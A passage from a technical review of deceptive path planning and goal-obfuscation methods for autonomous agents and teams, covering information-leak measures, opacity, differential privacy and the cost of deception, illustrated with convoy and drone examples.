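Savas and colleagues simulated that uncertainty on the streets of Manhattan. They used speed data published by Uber and assumed that speeds on each street follow a lognormal distribution, in which most trips are close to the typical speed and a few are much faster. The agent chooses its turns but can't control how long it takes to travel each street.

To keep track of time, they defined each state as a junction together with the time elapsed, in half-minute steps, so a 40-minute limit gives each junction 80 versions. They then replaced the condition about reaching the goal with a deadline that the agent had to meet with a probability of at least 0.8.

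The agent may miss its deadline at most one time in five. With a limit of 30 minutes, it takes a shortest route to its goal, because any feint would make it late too often. With 40 minutes, it heads for the decoy first. The planner calculates how much deception the deadline allows, which the 2017 strategies couldn't do because they can't represent a deadline that the agent is sometimes allowed to miss.

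The linear program plans the whole trip in advance, so if a street closes or the goal changes, the planner has to solve it again from the agent's current position. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* avoids this by planning only a few steps at a time. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) keeps the same observer and the same two kinds of deception but uses them to train a learning agent.

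### When the observer can block the road

The penalties for exaggeration and ambiguity depend only on what the observer believes, not on what it can do in response. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) showed where this fails. Its observer can place one obstacle at any of several points, and chooses the point where it expects the obstacle to lengthen the agent's journey most.

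On one grid, the observer could not hinder travel to some goals. The exaggeration method still produced detours to make those goals look more or less likely, which lengthened the journey without affecting where the obstacle went. On another grid, exaggeration produced only shortest paths, which the observer could block.

Suttle and colleagues kept the linear programs but changed the penalty. In one version, the penalty is the extra travel that the agent would actually face if the observer placed the obstacle that looked best to it. This returns to Ornik and Topcu's idea that a false belief is valuable only for what it changes. For example, the agent might feint to the right so that the observer blocks the right-hand passage and leaves the short route open.

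The new charges generally led to shorter journeys than the old ones when the observer acted during a critical period, in which a few steps could change both its beliefs and the damage it could do. But on the second grid, the older ambiguity method did better near the end of that period.

### Hiding how a team will divide

*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022; presented at the American Control Conference in 2024) extended the approach to teams. The team hides how it is allocated, such as half the drones to the harbour and half to the airfield, rather than a single destination. The observer knows the possible allocations and tries to work out which one is real.

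For each allocation, the observer expects a policy that is efficient up to a certain amount of randomness, much as before. All members of the team follow one policy, whose probabilities determine how the team spreads out. Chen and colleagues measure how far this policy departs from what the observer expects with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL). For two probability distributions *A* and *B*, it is

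KL(*A* ‖ *B*) = Σ *A*(*x*) × log(*A*(*x*) / *B*(*x*))

It is zero if the distributions are the same, and grows as *A* produces more outcomes that would be surprising under *B*. Here the outcomes are whole paths through the environment. The two forms of deception become:

- **Exaggeration:** maximise KL(team ‖ real allocation) − KL(team ‖ decoy allocation), using whichever decoy gives the largest value.
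- **Ambiguity:** minimise the largest KL between the team and any allocation on the list.

Suppose there is only one junction. The observer expects a team with the real allocation to split evenly there, and a team with the decoy allocation to send 90 per cent left. If the team sends 90 per cent left, its divergence is 0.37 from the first expectation and zero from the second, so its exaggeration score is 0.37.

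That score is the average amount by which each member's choice raises the log odds of the decoy. Ten members together raise the log odds by about 3.7, so an observer who began with equal priors will typically consider the decoy about 40 times as likely as the true goal. A large team can therefore mislead an observer much faster than a single agent can, but it also reveals its goal faster if it behaves honestly. To stay ambiguous, the team should send about 73 per cent of its members to the left, which puts it at a distance of 0.11 from both expectations.

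A team can't stay deceptive to the end. If one allocation sends no drones to the harbour, even a single drone arriving there would be impossible under that allocation, making the divergence infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore split the journey into a deceptive phase with a fixed number of steps and a second phase in which every drone takes the quickest route to its goal. For exaggeration, they solve one linear program per candidate allocation, while ambiguity requires only a single convex program. Convex programs are a broader class of problem in which any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall.

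The test used a 10-by-10 grid with three goals and two possible allocations, which split the team either between the first and second goals or between the second and third. The deceptive phase lasted five steps. The exaggerating team set off as if it had the decoy allocation, while the ambiguous team took the only route that was plausible for both allocations.

Chen and colleagues then showed sample paths at five stages to 320 people, three of whom later withdrew. Participants guessed the two goals and rated their confidence. They gained their full confidence rating as points if both goals were right, gained half of it if one was right, and lost all of it if both were wrong. Both deceptive policies led to lower scores than honest behaviour, especially before step 16, and exaggeration lowered scores more than ambiguity. By step 20, the team had reached or nearly reached its goals, and people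 scored highly in every condition.

Half of the participants knew that the study was about deception. Chen and colleagues expected this knowledge to help, but found no consistent difference between the two groups. People who have been warned still don't know which way the team is trying to mislead them, and they have a reason to doubt honest paths.

The study also compared honest behaviour under the two allocations, which should have been equally easy to read. People scored higher when the goals were closer to the start. Chen and colleagues suspected that participants might favour the right-hand side of the screen, so they repeated the test with the layout flipped and got the same result. They concluded that people tend to guess nearby goals. They also suggested that geometry could explain the result, because the honest paths to the more distant goals pass close to the last deceptive point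 and so look misleading even when the team isn't trying to deceive. If people do favour nearby goals, the equal priors in most of these models are wrong for human observers, and an agent with a distant goal starts with an advantage that its planner doesn't account for.

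## 2018 to 2026: limiting the information that actions reveal

The planners in earlier sections choose actions based on a particular model of the observer, and may fail against an observer who reasons differently. From 2018, some researchers instead tried to limit how much information an agent's behaviour carries about its goal. If the behaviour carries almost no information about the goal, no method of inference can reliably recover the goal from it.

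### Measuring a leak in bits

Let G be the goal and Y everything the observer sees. H(G) is the entropy of the goal before the agent moves. The *conditional entropy* H(G | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the behaviour:

H(G | Y) = −Σ P(*g*, *y*) × log₂ P(*g* | *y*), summed over all goals *g* and observations *y*

The *mutual information* is the difference between the two:

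I(G; Y) = H(G) − H(G | Y)

Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, call this difference the leaked information. It is zero if the behaviour is the same for every goal, and equals H(G) if the behaviour always reveals the goal.

Suppose the convoy is equally likely to be going to the airport or the embassy, so the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. At a fork, the convoy turns left with probability 0.9 if its goal is the airport, and right with probability 0.9 if its goal is the embassy. After either turn, the observer gives the matching goal a probability of 0.9. This leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the turn has leaked 0.53 bits. If the convoy used a probability of 0.6 instead, the turn would leak only 0.03 bits.

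A useful limit on the information that actions reveal has to cover the whole journey, because small leaks add up. If a convoy turns towards its real destination with a probability of 0.6 at each fork, an observer who sees one turn guesses wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the convoy chooses independently at each fork, an observer who goes by the majority of turns is wrong about 27 per cent of the time after ten forks and about 2 per cent of the time after 100.

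These calculations assume that the observer knows the convoy's probabilities. The limit also holds for an observer who doesn't know them, because that observer can't do better on average. Hespanha's defender leaked no information in this sense when both targets set off the sensors equally often.

### What a limit on the leak guarantees

*Fano's inequality* turns the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If there are M goals and the observer guesses wrong with probability *e*, then:

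H(G | Y) ≤ h(*e*) + *e* × log₂(M − 1)

Here h(*e*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *e*. The inequality follows from counting the bits needed to correct the observer's guess. Saying whether the guess is right takes h(*e*) bits on average. If it is wrong, identifying the real goal among the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more bits.

Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits. If the behaviour leaks at most 0.5 bits, at least 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain. An error rate of 35 per cent makes the right-hand side 1.49, just below the required 1.5, so any observer must be wrong at least about 35 per cent of the time. An observer who saw nothing would be wrong 75 per cent of the time.

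*Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version that replaces h(*e*) with its maximum of 1, which gives 32 per cent in this example. This version can't be used for a yes-or-no secret, because it divides by log₂(M − 1), which is then zero.

The guarantee is an average over many journeys. A convoy that revealed its goal completely on a quarter of its journeys and revealed nothing on the rest would also leak 0.5 bits on average. Observers would be wrong 56 per cent of the time overall, but they would always identify the goal on the journeys that revealed it.

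### Training an agent to share or hide its goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, built the leak into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Their agent maximises

expected reward + *w* × information about the goal

A positive weight *w* trains the agent to make its goal clear, and a negative one trains it to hide the goal. They measure the information in two ways:

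- *Action information*, I(A; G | S), is what an action reveals to an observer who also sees the state.
- *State information*, I(S; G), is what the state alone reveals.

State information suits an observer who can't see the agent's actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints. However, using it requires the training program to count how often the agent visits each state under each goal.

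The program calculates action information by comparing the policy for the current goal with the average of the policies for all goals. At the fork, the average policy turns left half the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the airport policy (0.9 left, 0.1 right) and this average is 0.53 bits, the same leak as before.

Training with action information repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a goal at random and runs the agent until the episode ends.
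2. At each step, it calculates the divergence between the policy for that goal and the average policy.
3. It adds *w* times the divergence to the reward, so with a negative *w* a revealing step costs the agent reward.
4. It adjusts the policy to collect more of this modified reward later, and also directly changes the divergence in the current state.

The average sum of the divergences over an episode is at least as large as the information the whole path reveals. Keeping the undiscounted sum low therefore also limits the information that many small steps can reveal together.

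The agent trains alone, without an observer or a model of one. Strouse and colleagues introduced an observer only after training, as a second agent that had to reach the same goal and could learn which one it was only by watching the first. On a 5-by-5 grid with goals in the two top corners, the agent trained to hide its goal went straight up for as long as it could before turning, which was still one of the shortest paths. The observer took about 30 per cent longer to reach the goal than when it watched an agent trained to share its goal. When it watched an agent trained without either incentive, its time was between the two, but closer to its time with the sharing agent.

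In another game, hiding the goal could require a longer route. Each agent needed a key to open the right door and could carry only one. The first agent could take a key that fitted only its own door, or make a detour for a master key that fitted both. The observer started closer to the doors, so it could win if it learned the goal early. An agent with no incentive to hide always took the shortest route, and the observer beat or tied with it in nearly every episode. The agent trained to hide its goal made the detour from about half of its starting positions, and the observer then beat or tied with it much less than half the time.

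The weight *w* sets the penalty for leaking information but doesn't limit how much the agent can leak. The designer can't tell from *w* alone how many bits the trained agent will leak or how much reward it will give up. The agent may also give up reward to hide patterns that no real observer could detect. Strouse and colleagues give the example of an observer too simple to decode everything the behaviour reveals.

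### A random path can still reveal its goal

Entropy can also measure how hard a path is to predict. In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) looked for the policy that makes an agent's path as random as possible while still completing a task with a required probability. A robot on a mission could use such a policy to avoid an ambush.

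Tossing a coin at every junction does not always maximize the entropy of the path. In one of their examples, the agent first chooses between two branches, one of which later splits into two routes while the other has only one. Coin tosses would give the three paths probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The best policy takes the branch that splits two thirds of the time, so that each path has a probability of one third and the entropy is 1.58 bits.

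The entropy of a whole path is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to a state multiplied by the uncertainty about the next state. This makes the search a convex program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. If the agent can loop, the entropy may have no upper limit, so the planner also needs a limit on the expected path length.

In tests on a grid, the paths became easier to predict when the agent had to visit more places in a set order. In a randomly generated MDP with 200 states, the most reliable policy completed the task 75 per cent of the time. When the agent had to succeed only 50 per cent of the time, following its path took an observer about twice as many yes-or-no checks as it did with an earlier randomisation method.

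The observer in these tests already knew the task, so the policy only had to hide the path. It would do little to hide a convoy's destination. If three roads lead only to the embassy, a convoy that picks one at random has a path entropy of 1.58 bits, but any of the three reveals its destination.

Even random behaviour can reveal how much an agent values each option. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, studied agents that act as randomly as possible while still earning a required reward. Such an agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Suppose three turns at a junction are worth 2, 1 and 0. The agent might take them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, or, if it needs less reward, 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. An observer can work out the same ranking in both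 cases, but needs to watch for longer in the second.

They proved that this holds for whole policies. An observer who knows how often the agent takes each action in each state can use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to recover one that ranks all policies in the same order as the real one. This is true whenever the agent is required to earn more than completely random behaviour would. In experiments with only ten demonstrations, a policy optimised for the recovered rewards earned nearly as much as the best possible one, even when the agent had sacrificed a lot of reward to be random.

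To hide its task, a planner has to measure entropy over the possible tasks. *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications* (Hibbard, Savas and colleagues, 2019) does this for an agent that must deliver supplies to location C without revealing that A and B are decoys. The observer is assumed to give each delivery a probability proportional to the chance that the agent's policy completes it. If the agent always visits C and visits A and B half the time each, the observer gives C a probability of 0.5 and A and B 0.25 each, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. Visiting all three every time raises the entropy to its maximum of 1.58 bits. Because this measure assumes a particular rule for the observer, it is less general than a limit on mutual information. Liu and colleagues' later ambiguity model, which uses entropy over candidate reward functions, has the same limitation.

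### Keeping a secret while earning enough reward

*Opacity* means that an observer can't infer a secret from what they see. In its original form, it requires every path on which the secret is true to look the same to the observer as some path on which it is false. As with Kulkarni's *k*-ambiguous plans, the observer may still be almost certain of the secret.

In their 2024 and 2025 papers, Shi and colleagues maximise the conditional entropy of a secret given the sensor readings, while keeping the agent's expected reward at or above a chosen minimum. The observer knows the map, the policy and how often the sensors fail, but sees only the sensor readings. The secret may be whether the agent ends in one of several secret places, or where it started. The starting-state secret can also include the agent's goal, if the planner treats the goal as part of that state. The 2025 paper adds a third secret,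 the agent's progress through a task.

The program combines the two aims in one score:

H(secret | readings) + λ × (expected reward − required reward)

It alternates between changing the policy to raise this score and adjusting λ. λ goes up when the agent earns too little, so that reward counts for more, and goes down when the agent earns more than it needs.

The conditional entropy depends on the whole sequence of readings, so the program can't split it into a reward for each step. To the observer, the agent is a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unseen state changes at every step and produces a reading. Standard formulas give the probability of each state after each reading. The program differentiates these formulas to calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the entropy, and averages the result over a sample of reading sequences. The method finds a local optimum, so a better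 policy may exist.

| Secret | Uncertainty left (bits) | Maximum | Reward earned | Reward required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent ends in a secret place, 2024 | 0.930 | 1 | 0.328 | 0.3 |
| Which of four corners it started in, 2024 | 0.329 | 2 | 0.301 | 0.3 |
| Whether the agent ends in a secret place, 2025 | 0.888 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.3 |
| Which of three cells it started in, 2025 | 1.01 | 1.58 | 0.311 | 0.3 |
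| Progress through a task, 2025 | 1.115 | 1.585 | 0.207 | 0.2 |

By Fano's inequality, an observer left with 0.930 bits of uncertainty is wrong at least about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The agent was much worse at hiding its starting corner in 2024, when it leaked 1.67 of the 2 bits. The sensors detected it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in 2025, and each corner led to different readings.

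Random behaviour again hid information poorly. In 2024, agents rewarded for random actions left the observer with less than 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the secret places. In 2025, the observer misjudged the agent's progress 38 per cent of the time when the agent used the opacity method, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it behaved randomly. Unlike random behaviour, the opacity method takes into account where the sensors are and how often they fail.

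The score for the secret places doesn't always reflect how much the agent leaks. An agent that never went near them would leak nothing, because the observer would have nothing to learn, but it would score zero. To score close to 1, the agent has to end in a secret place about half the time. The measure therefore suits an agent that sometimes needs to go there, not one that only needs to avoid suspicion.

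The 2025 paper also shows that memory can help. In its example, an agent has two steps and can wait at the start or move at random to one of two places, one of them secret. A sensor at each place detects it half the time. An agent with memory can wait once and then move, so the sensors have only one chance to detect it. This leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. An agent without memory must use the same probabilities at both steps, and can leave the observer with at most about 0.41 bits. Even with memory, a sensor detects the agent on half of its journeys, and the observer then knows exactly where it is.

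If the agent's side controls the sensors, it can change what they release instead of how the agent moves. *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems* (Udupa, 2025) uses the same measure to decide which sensor information to withhold at each moment, within a limit on cost.

### Unpredictable, hidden or misleading

Making a path unpredictable, hiding the goal and giving the observer a false belief are three separate aims, and behaviour that achieves one may fail at the others. The table uses the earlier example of a convoy with two equally likely destinations to show what an observer can conclude before the convoy's last turn.

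| Behaviour | Entropy of the path, given the goal | Leak about the goal | Observer who knows the policy | Naive observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two direct roads at random, with a different pair for each goal | 1 bit | 1 bit | Knows the goal | Believes the right goal |
| Takes the same road midway between the goals, whichever is real | 0 | 0 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sets out on the direct road to the other goal | 0 | 1 bit | Knows the goal | Believes the wrong goal |

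The convoy in the last row completely deceives the naive observer, but its behaviour leaks everything about its destination to anyone who knows its habits. A low leak never misleads an observer who knows the policy. This observer may guess wrong on a particular day, but when it gives the airport a probability of 0.6, the convoy goes there 60 per cent of the time. The convoy can reliably send an assassin to the wrong place only if the assassin has a mistaken idea of how the convoy behaves.

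Recent work on continuous space uses a single measure for both the observer's uncertainty and its false beliefs. The observer in *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) keeps many guesses about where the agent is going and when it will arrive, and gives more weight to those that fit each new sighting. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2026), in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, plan against this observer. They point out that a stable controller, which corrects an agent's deviations and brings it to its goal, makes the goal easier to infer.

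They define "information leakage" as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's real intention and the observer's estimate, although a higher value means that the observer is further from the truth. The divergence is high when the observer is unsure and higher when the observer is confident of a wrong goal. The agent tries to keep the divergence above a threshold with high probability while staying close enough to its planned route.

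The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and weakens with each one. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, the method guarantees only a 61 per cent chance of staying above the threshold for 50 steps. Guaranteeing a 95 per cent chance would require a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent per step. Wang and colleagues found that the agent can meet both requirements if it may stray far enough from its route, but they haven't proved that it must fail when the limit is tight. They also leave open how a real agent would find out what the observer believes.

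### How differential privacy differs

*Differential privacy* also limits what an observer can learn, but it does so by adding random noise to data. Researchers developed it to protect individual entries in databases, and it can also protect the data used to train a model. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any two similar inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set of outputs *S*:

P(*M*(*x*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*x*′) in *S*) + δ

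Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) applies differential privacy to an agent's rewards by adding noise to each one and then planning with the noisy values. Later computation on those values cannot weaken the guarantee, so it also covers the agent's behaviour and any inference an observer draws from it. In simulations with ε at 1.3, the agents lost as little as 5 per cent of their total reward on average.

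The guarantee depends on which reward functions count as similar, and here two are similar if they differ in a single entry by no more than a chosen amount *b*. If *b* is 1, an observer will struggle to tell whether reaching the embassy is worth 100 points or 101, but may easily see that the agent wants to go there. Benvenuti and colleagues give designers guidelines for choosing rewards so that the agent still seeks its goals after the noise is added. To hide whether the embassy is worth 100 points or nothing, *b* would have to be 100. With ε at 1.3 and δ at 0.05, their formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 150 points, which could easily send the agent to the wrong destination.

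Noise can also protect an MDP's transition probabilities. In *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes*, Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020) add noise to them for cases such as a company whose investments could reveal what it knows about a market. They show that the agent loses more reward as privacy gets stronger.

Chirra and colleagues argue that differential privacy is a poor defence against inverse reinforcement learning, because two similar reward functions can both reveal which policies the agent prefers. They also object that adding noise, unlike using the opacity planners, doesn't guarantee the agent a minimum reward. Differential privacy does hold for every pair of similar inputs, whatever else the observer knows, whereas a limit on mutual information holds only on average and for a given set of priors. Under such a limit, an observer with a tip-off about the embassy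 may need very little more information to be sure.

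## 2020 to 2026: what deception costs and how planners limit it

An agent that visits a decoy or waits between two goals takes a longer path. Masters and Sardina measured the extra distance after planning their paths. From 2020, several researchers accounted for it during planning, either by setting a limit on it or by trying to keep it low.

They usually express it as a share of the cheapest path's cost:

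extra cost = (cost of the path − optimal cost) / optimal cost

If the convoy takes a 12-kilometre route to an embassy 10 kilometres away, it drives 20 per cent farther than necessary. The figure for several journeys depends on how one combines them. If the convoy also drives 100 kilometres without a detour, the average increase is 10 per cent and the largest is 20 per cent, but the total distance rises by only 1.8 per cent. Takahashi and Fukunaga (2024), in *On the Transit Obfuscation Problem*, use the average percentage, while Bernardini and colleagues use the largest. The figures of 15 and 74 per cent for the pruned and decoy-first strategies of 2017 compare average path lengths.

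### Budget, requirement or weight

A planner can set deception against cost in three ways:

- It can look for the most deceptive path within a cost budget.
- It can look for the cheapest path that achieves a required level of deception.
- It can minimise a weighted sum, cost − *w* × deception, with no limit on either.

A budget or a requirement is easy to state, because the convoy's planners know how much fuel they have or how close they want to get to the embassy while keeping their destination hidden. The weight *w* is harder to choose, because it is an exchange rate, such as kilometres per bit of uncertainty, that the problem doesn't specify. It also depends on the units, so measuring roads in metres instead of kilometres means multiplying *w* by 1,000. The observer's uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit with two goals but can reach 2.32 bits with five, so the same *w* may justify a longer detour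 just because the map has more decoys.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose a convoy has three possible routes of 10, 12 and 14 kilometres, with deception scores of 0, 0.4 and 1. The planner picks the shortest route if *w* is below 4 and the longest if *w* is above 4. It never picks the middle route at any weight, but it would if it maximised deception within a budget of 12 kilometres.

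Cost and deception can be compared directly if they are measured in the same unit. Suttle and colleagues measure a false belief by its effect on the agent's travel costs, but this requires knowing the cost of each response the observer might make.

### The most deception within a budget

Xu and colleagues set a budget and solve the problem with an integer programme. Each stretch of road, in each direction, has a variable that is 1 if the convoy uses it and 0 if it doesn't. The programme maximises the sum, over all the roads used, of

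(1 + deception at the end of the road) × length of the road

As in Savas and colleagues' linear program, the convoy must leave each junction as often as it enters it, except at the start and the real goal. The total length of its route must not exceed the budget.

The deception at each junction is calculated from the naive observer's posterior. As in 2017, simulation is measured by the decoy's lead over the real goal, and dissimulation by entropy. A third measure, *combination*, is a weighted average of the two.

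A convoy bound for the embassy adds 1.45 × 2 = 2.9 to the simulation score by taking a 2-kilometre road to the junction where the observer gives the airport a probability of 0.71 and the embassy 0.26. If the two probabilities were reversed, the road would still add 0.55 × 2 = 1.1. No road can lower the score, because the difference between two probabilities is never below −1. The convoy therefore gains nothing by saving fuel, and a large fuel budget produces routes with loops. The score also counts a deceptive kilometre near the start as much as one near the embassy, although deception near the embassy leaves an assassin less time to react.

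The program returns a set of roads without their order. Xu and colleagues show that if a route leaves a junction twice, one of the exits must lead back to it, so a second program puts that loop first. This assumes the roads form a single connected route, which the published conditions don't guarantee, because a set of roads that includes a separate loop elsewhere on the map would also satisfy them.

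The first comparison of the strategies used an 11-by-11 grid with one decoy and gave the integer programme a budget of 13.07. The table shows whether the observer was deceived at each of five checks before the last deceptive point.

| Strategy | Path cost | Extra cost | Deceptive checks | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 8.24 | – | 2 of 5 | 0.7 ms |
| Decoy first | 15.66 | 90% | 5 of 5 | 2 ms |
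| Pruned | 13.07 | 59% | 5 of 5 | 66 ms |
| Simulation | 13.07 | 59% | 5 of 5 | 850 ms |
| Dissimulation | 11.07 | 34% | 3 of 5 | 221 ms |
| Combination | 13.07 | 59% | 5 of 5 | 145 ms |

Here the integer programme did no better than pruning and took longer. But it lets the user make the route more or less deceptive by changing the budget, which the 2017 strategies don't allow.

On larger game maps, Xu and colleagues gave the programme the same budget as the direct path to the target node and tested the routes on the recogniser that uses more of the agent's history. Simulation did better than pruning when there were two goals and about as well when there were three to five. Dissimulation did worse than pruning with two or three goals and better with four or five. Combination did better than pruning in every case.

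The combination strategy weighted its two measures equally, but their scales differ. The simulation measure runs from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Entropy, the dissimulation measure, has a range of 1 bit with two goals, 2 bits with four and 2.32 bits with five. This may be why the combination strategy performed like simulation with up to three goals and like dissimulation with four or more.

### What a faster planner gives up

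The programme is slow on large maps because it has a variable for each connection between positions, and one test map has 8,895 positions and 66,783 connections. In *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) merge blocks of squares to make a smaller map and plan a deceptive route on it. They then add the points on this route to a sparse graph of the full map, whose nodes are at the corners of obstacles, and plan again on that graph.

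The table gives their results for the combination strategy on 50 problems with three goals each. Preparation means calculating the observer's probabilities in advance.

| Map used for the first plan | Preparation | Planning | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 9,038 s | 35.3 s | 94% | 92% |
| Half the width | 1,112 s | 9.5 s | 88% | 82% |
| A quarter | 50 s | 7.3 s | 92% | 78% |
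| An eighth | 3 s | 5.6 s | 80% | 60% |

The last two columns show the share of paths still deceptive at the given percentage of the distance to the last deceptive point. Most of the loss comes late in the journey. At the 10 per cent mark, 96 per cent of paths were still deceptive even with the smallest map. At the 99 per cent mark, the share for simulation fell from 86 to 52 per cent. Close to the last deceptive point, a few squares can decide which goal looks most likely, and the small map merges those squares.

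### The least cost for a guaranteed ambiguity

Xu and colleagues plan one journey against an observer who doesn't know how the convoy chooses its route. Bernardini and colleagues plan routes to all the destinations together and assume that the observer knows all of these routes, so the convoy can use them repeatedly.

They measure how far the convoy still has to go when the roads it has taken first fit only one destination. The largest such distance in the set of routes is its *upper disclosing distance*. Their planner finds the lowest-cost set that keeps this distance below a chosen limit. Repeating the calculation with different limits also gives the smallest upper disclosing distance possible within a given budget.

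Searching every possible set of routes would be impractical, but Bernardini and colleagues proved that the planner needs to consider only two patterns. In the first, two destinations near each other share a route up to a fork close to both. The second protects an isolated destination by sending the route to a fork near it. One branch continues to that destination, and the other leads away to two destinations paired as in the first pattern.

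Suppose the convoy wants to keep its destination ambiguous until it is 1 kilometre away. The embassy and the hospital are each 1 kilometre from junction J, which is 9 kilometres from the start. The airport is 1 kilometre beyond junction K, which is 7 kilometres from the start by another road and 6 kilometres from J.

A convoy can hide whether it is going to the embassy or the hospital without a detour, because the shortest routes to both pass through J. Hiding that a convoy is going to the airport requires some convoys bound for the embassy or the hospital to drive through K as well. Their route is 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 kilometres instead of 10, which is 40 per cent longer. A convoy bound for the airport still drives the direct 8 kilometres, so only convoys bound for the other two places drive farther.

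The convoy chooses at random among the set's routes to its destination, so half of the journeys to the embassy and the hospital go through K. If all three destinations are equally common, an observer who sees the convoy at K should give the airport a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Like *k*-ambiguity, the guarantee covers only which destinations remain possible, so one can still look more likely than the others.

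If no two destinations share a fork closer than J, the convoy can't guarantee ambiguity any closer than 1 kilometre, however large its budget.

Planning the paths together matters when the observer learns them. In an example on a 10-by-10 grid, Bernardini and colleagues compared jointly planned paths with paths chosen separately to maximise each destination's ambiguity, as in Keren and colleagues' 2016 work. Once the observer knew the separately chosen paths, one destination had no ambiguity left. Joint planning kept it ambiguous for four steps with the same maximum path cost.

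The planner took less than 4 minutes on average for 12 destinations on a grid of 40,000 squares. Routes were shorter when the observer could see fewer junctions. The planner removes unseen junctions from the map and connects the visible ones directly, using the shortest unseen route between them.

### Hiding a stop along the way

Takahashi and Fukunaga use the term *transit obfuscation* for hiding a place an agent visits on the way to its destination, such as where a truck drops its cargo or which building a surveillance drone came to photograph. An agent reveals its destination by stopping there, but a place it passes on the way can stay secret permanently. In their problem, the observer knows the start and end of the journey, sees the entire route and can run the agent's planner any number of times.

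A route is *(k, ℓ, m)-anonymous* if the planner would produce the same first *m* steps for at least *k* candidate places, all at least a distance *ℓ* apart. The spacing makes it harder for the observer to block all the candidates at once. If *m* is infinite, even the complete route doesn't reveal which of the *k* places mattered.

Such a complete guarantee requires the agent to pass, or at least see, all *k* places. The planner divides the candidates into groups of at least *k* without using the secret, then picks the shortest route that covers the group containing the real place. It produces the same route for every place in the group, so the observer learns nothing more from another run.

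Finding the best route is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The choice of groups greatly affects the route's cost. With 16 candidates and *k* = 2, pairing them at random added an average of 58 per cent to the cost, compared with 21 per cent for the best pairing the planner found in five minutes. The planner proved its pairing optimal in every problem with 8 candidates, 47 per cent of those with 12 and none with 16.

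If the agent has to hide its goal for only *m* steps, it can follow the group's route for that long and then finish its task by the shortest route. In another method, the agent heads for a point central to the group and wanders at random for any steps left. Planning this way takes under a tenth of a second, compared with 64 seconds for the grouping method, and can give shorter routes when the goal doesn't need to stay hidden for long. When the goal has to stay hidden for five times the length of the shortest path, the wandering makes the journey more than five times as long as necessary.

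### Planning a few steps at a time

All these planners choose a complete route before the agent leaves. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, from May 2026, describes a planner that looks only a few steps ahead and repeats a short loop:

1. It lists the possible sequences of the next few moves.
2. It gives each sequence a cost, which is a weighted sum of terms for progress towards the real goal and for deception. Terms for time and smoothness are optional.
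3. It draws one sequence at random from a Boltzmann distribution, with probability proportional to exp(−λ × cost).
4. The agent makes some or all of these moves, updates the weights if necessary, and starts again.

A higher λ makes the choice less random. In the main test of exaggeration, λ was 0.8 and the planner looked three moves ahead. While the agent was feinting, each unit of progress towards the decoy lowered the cost by 4, which made a sequence of moves about 25 times as likely (exp(0.8 × 4)). Later, each unit of progress towards the real goal lowered the cost by 10, which made a sequence about 3,000 times as likely. Switching the weights abruptly or changing them gradually produced feints of different shapes.

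The weighted sum is flexible, but its weights and λ are hard to interpret separately, because doubling all the weights and halving λ would leave every probability unchanged. In the experiments, the weights on deception and progress were 4 and 10 for exaggeration, 4 and 4 for ambiguity, and 2 and 8 in another test, while λ ranged from 0.6 to 12.

The planner also measures distances instead of the observer's beliefs, a weakness it shares with the 2017 strategy that biased the search towards the decoy. To create ambiguity, it tries to keep the agent equally far from the real goal and the decoy. If the real goal were 10 units from the start and the decoy 8, the naive observer, with equal priors and β = 1, would give the real goal a probability of 0.88 at any point equally far from both.

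In simulations, the agent kept up its feint while steering around an obstacle, and it followed a decoy that moved during the journey. Its paths stayed close to a path produced by Savas and colleagues' linear program when λ was 12, and spread out more when λ was 4.

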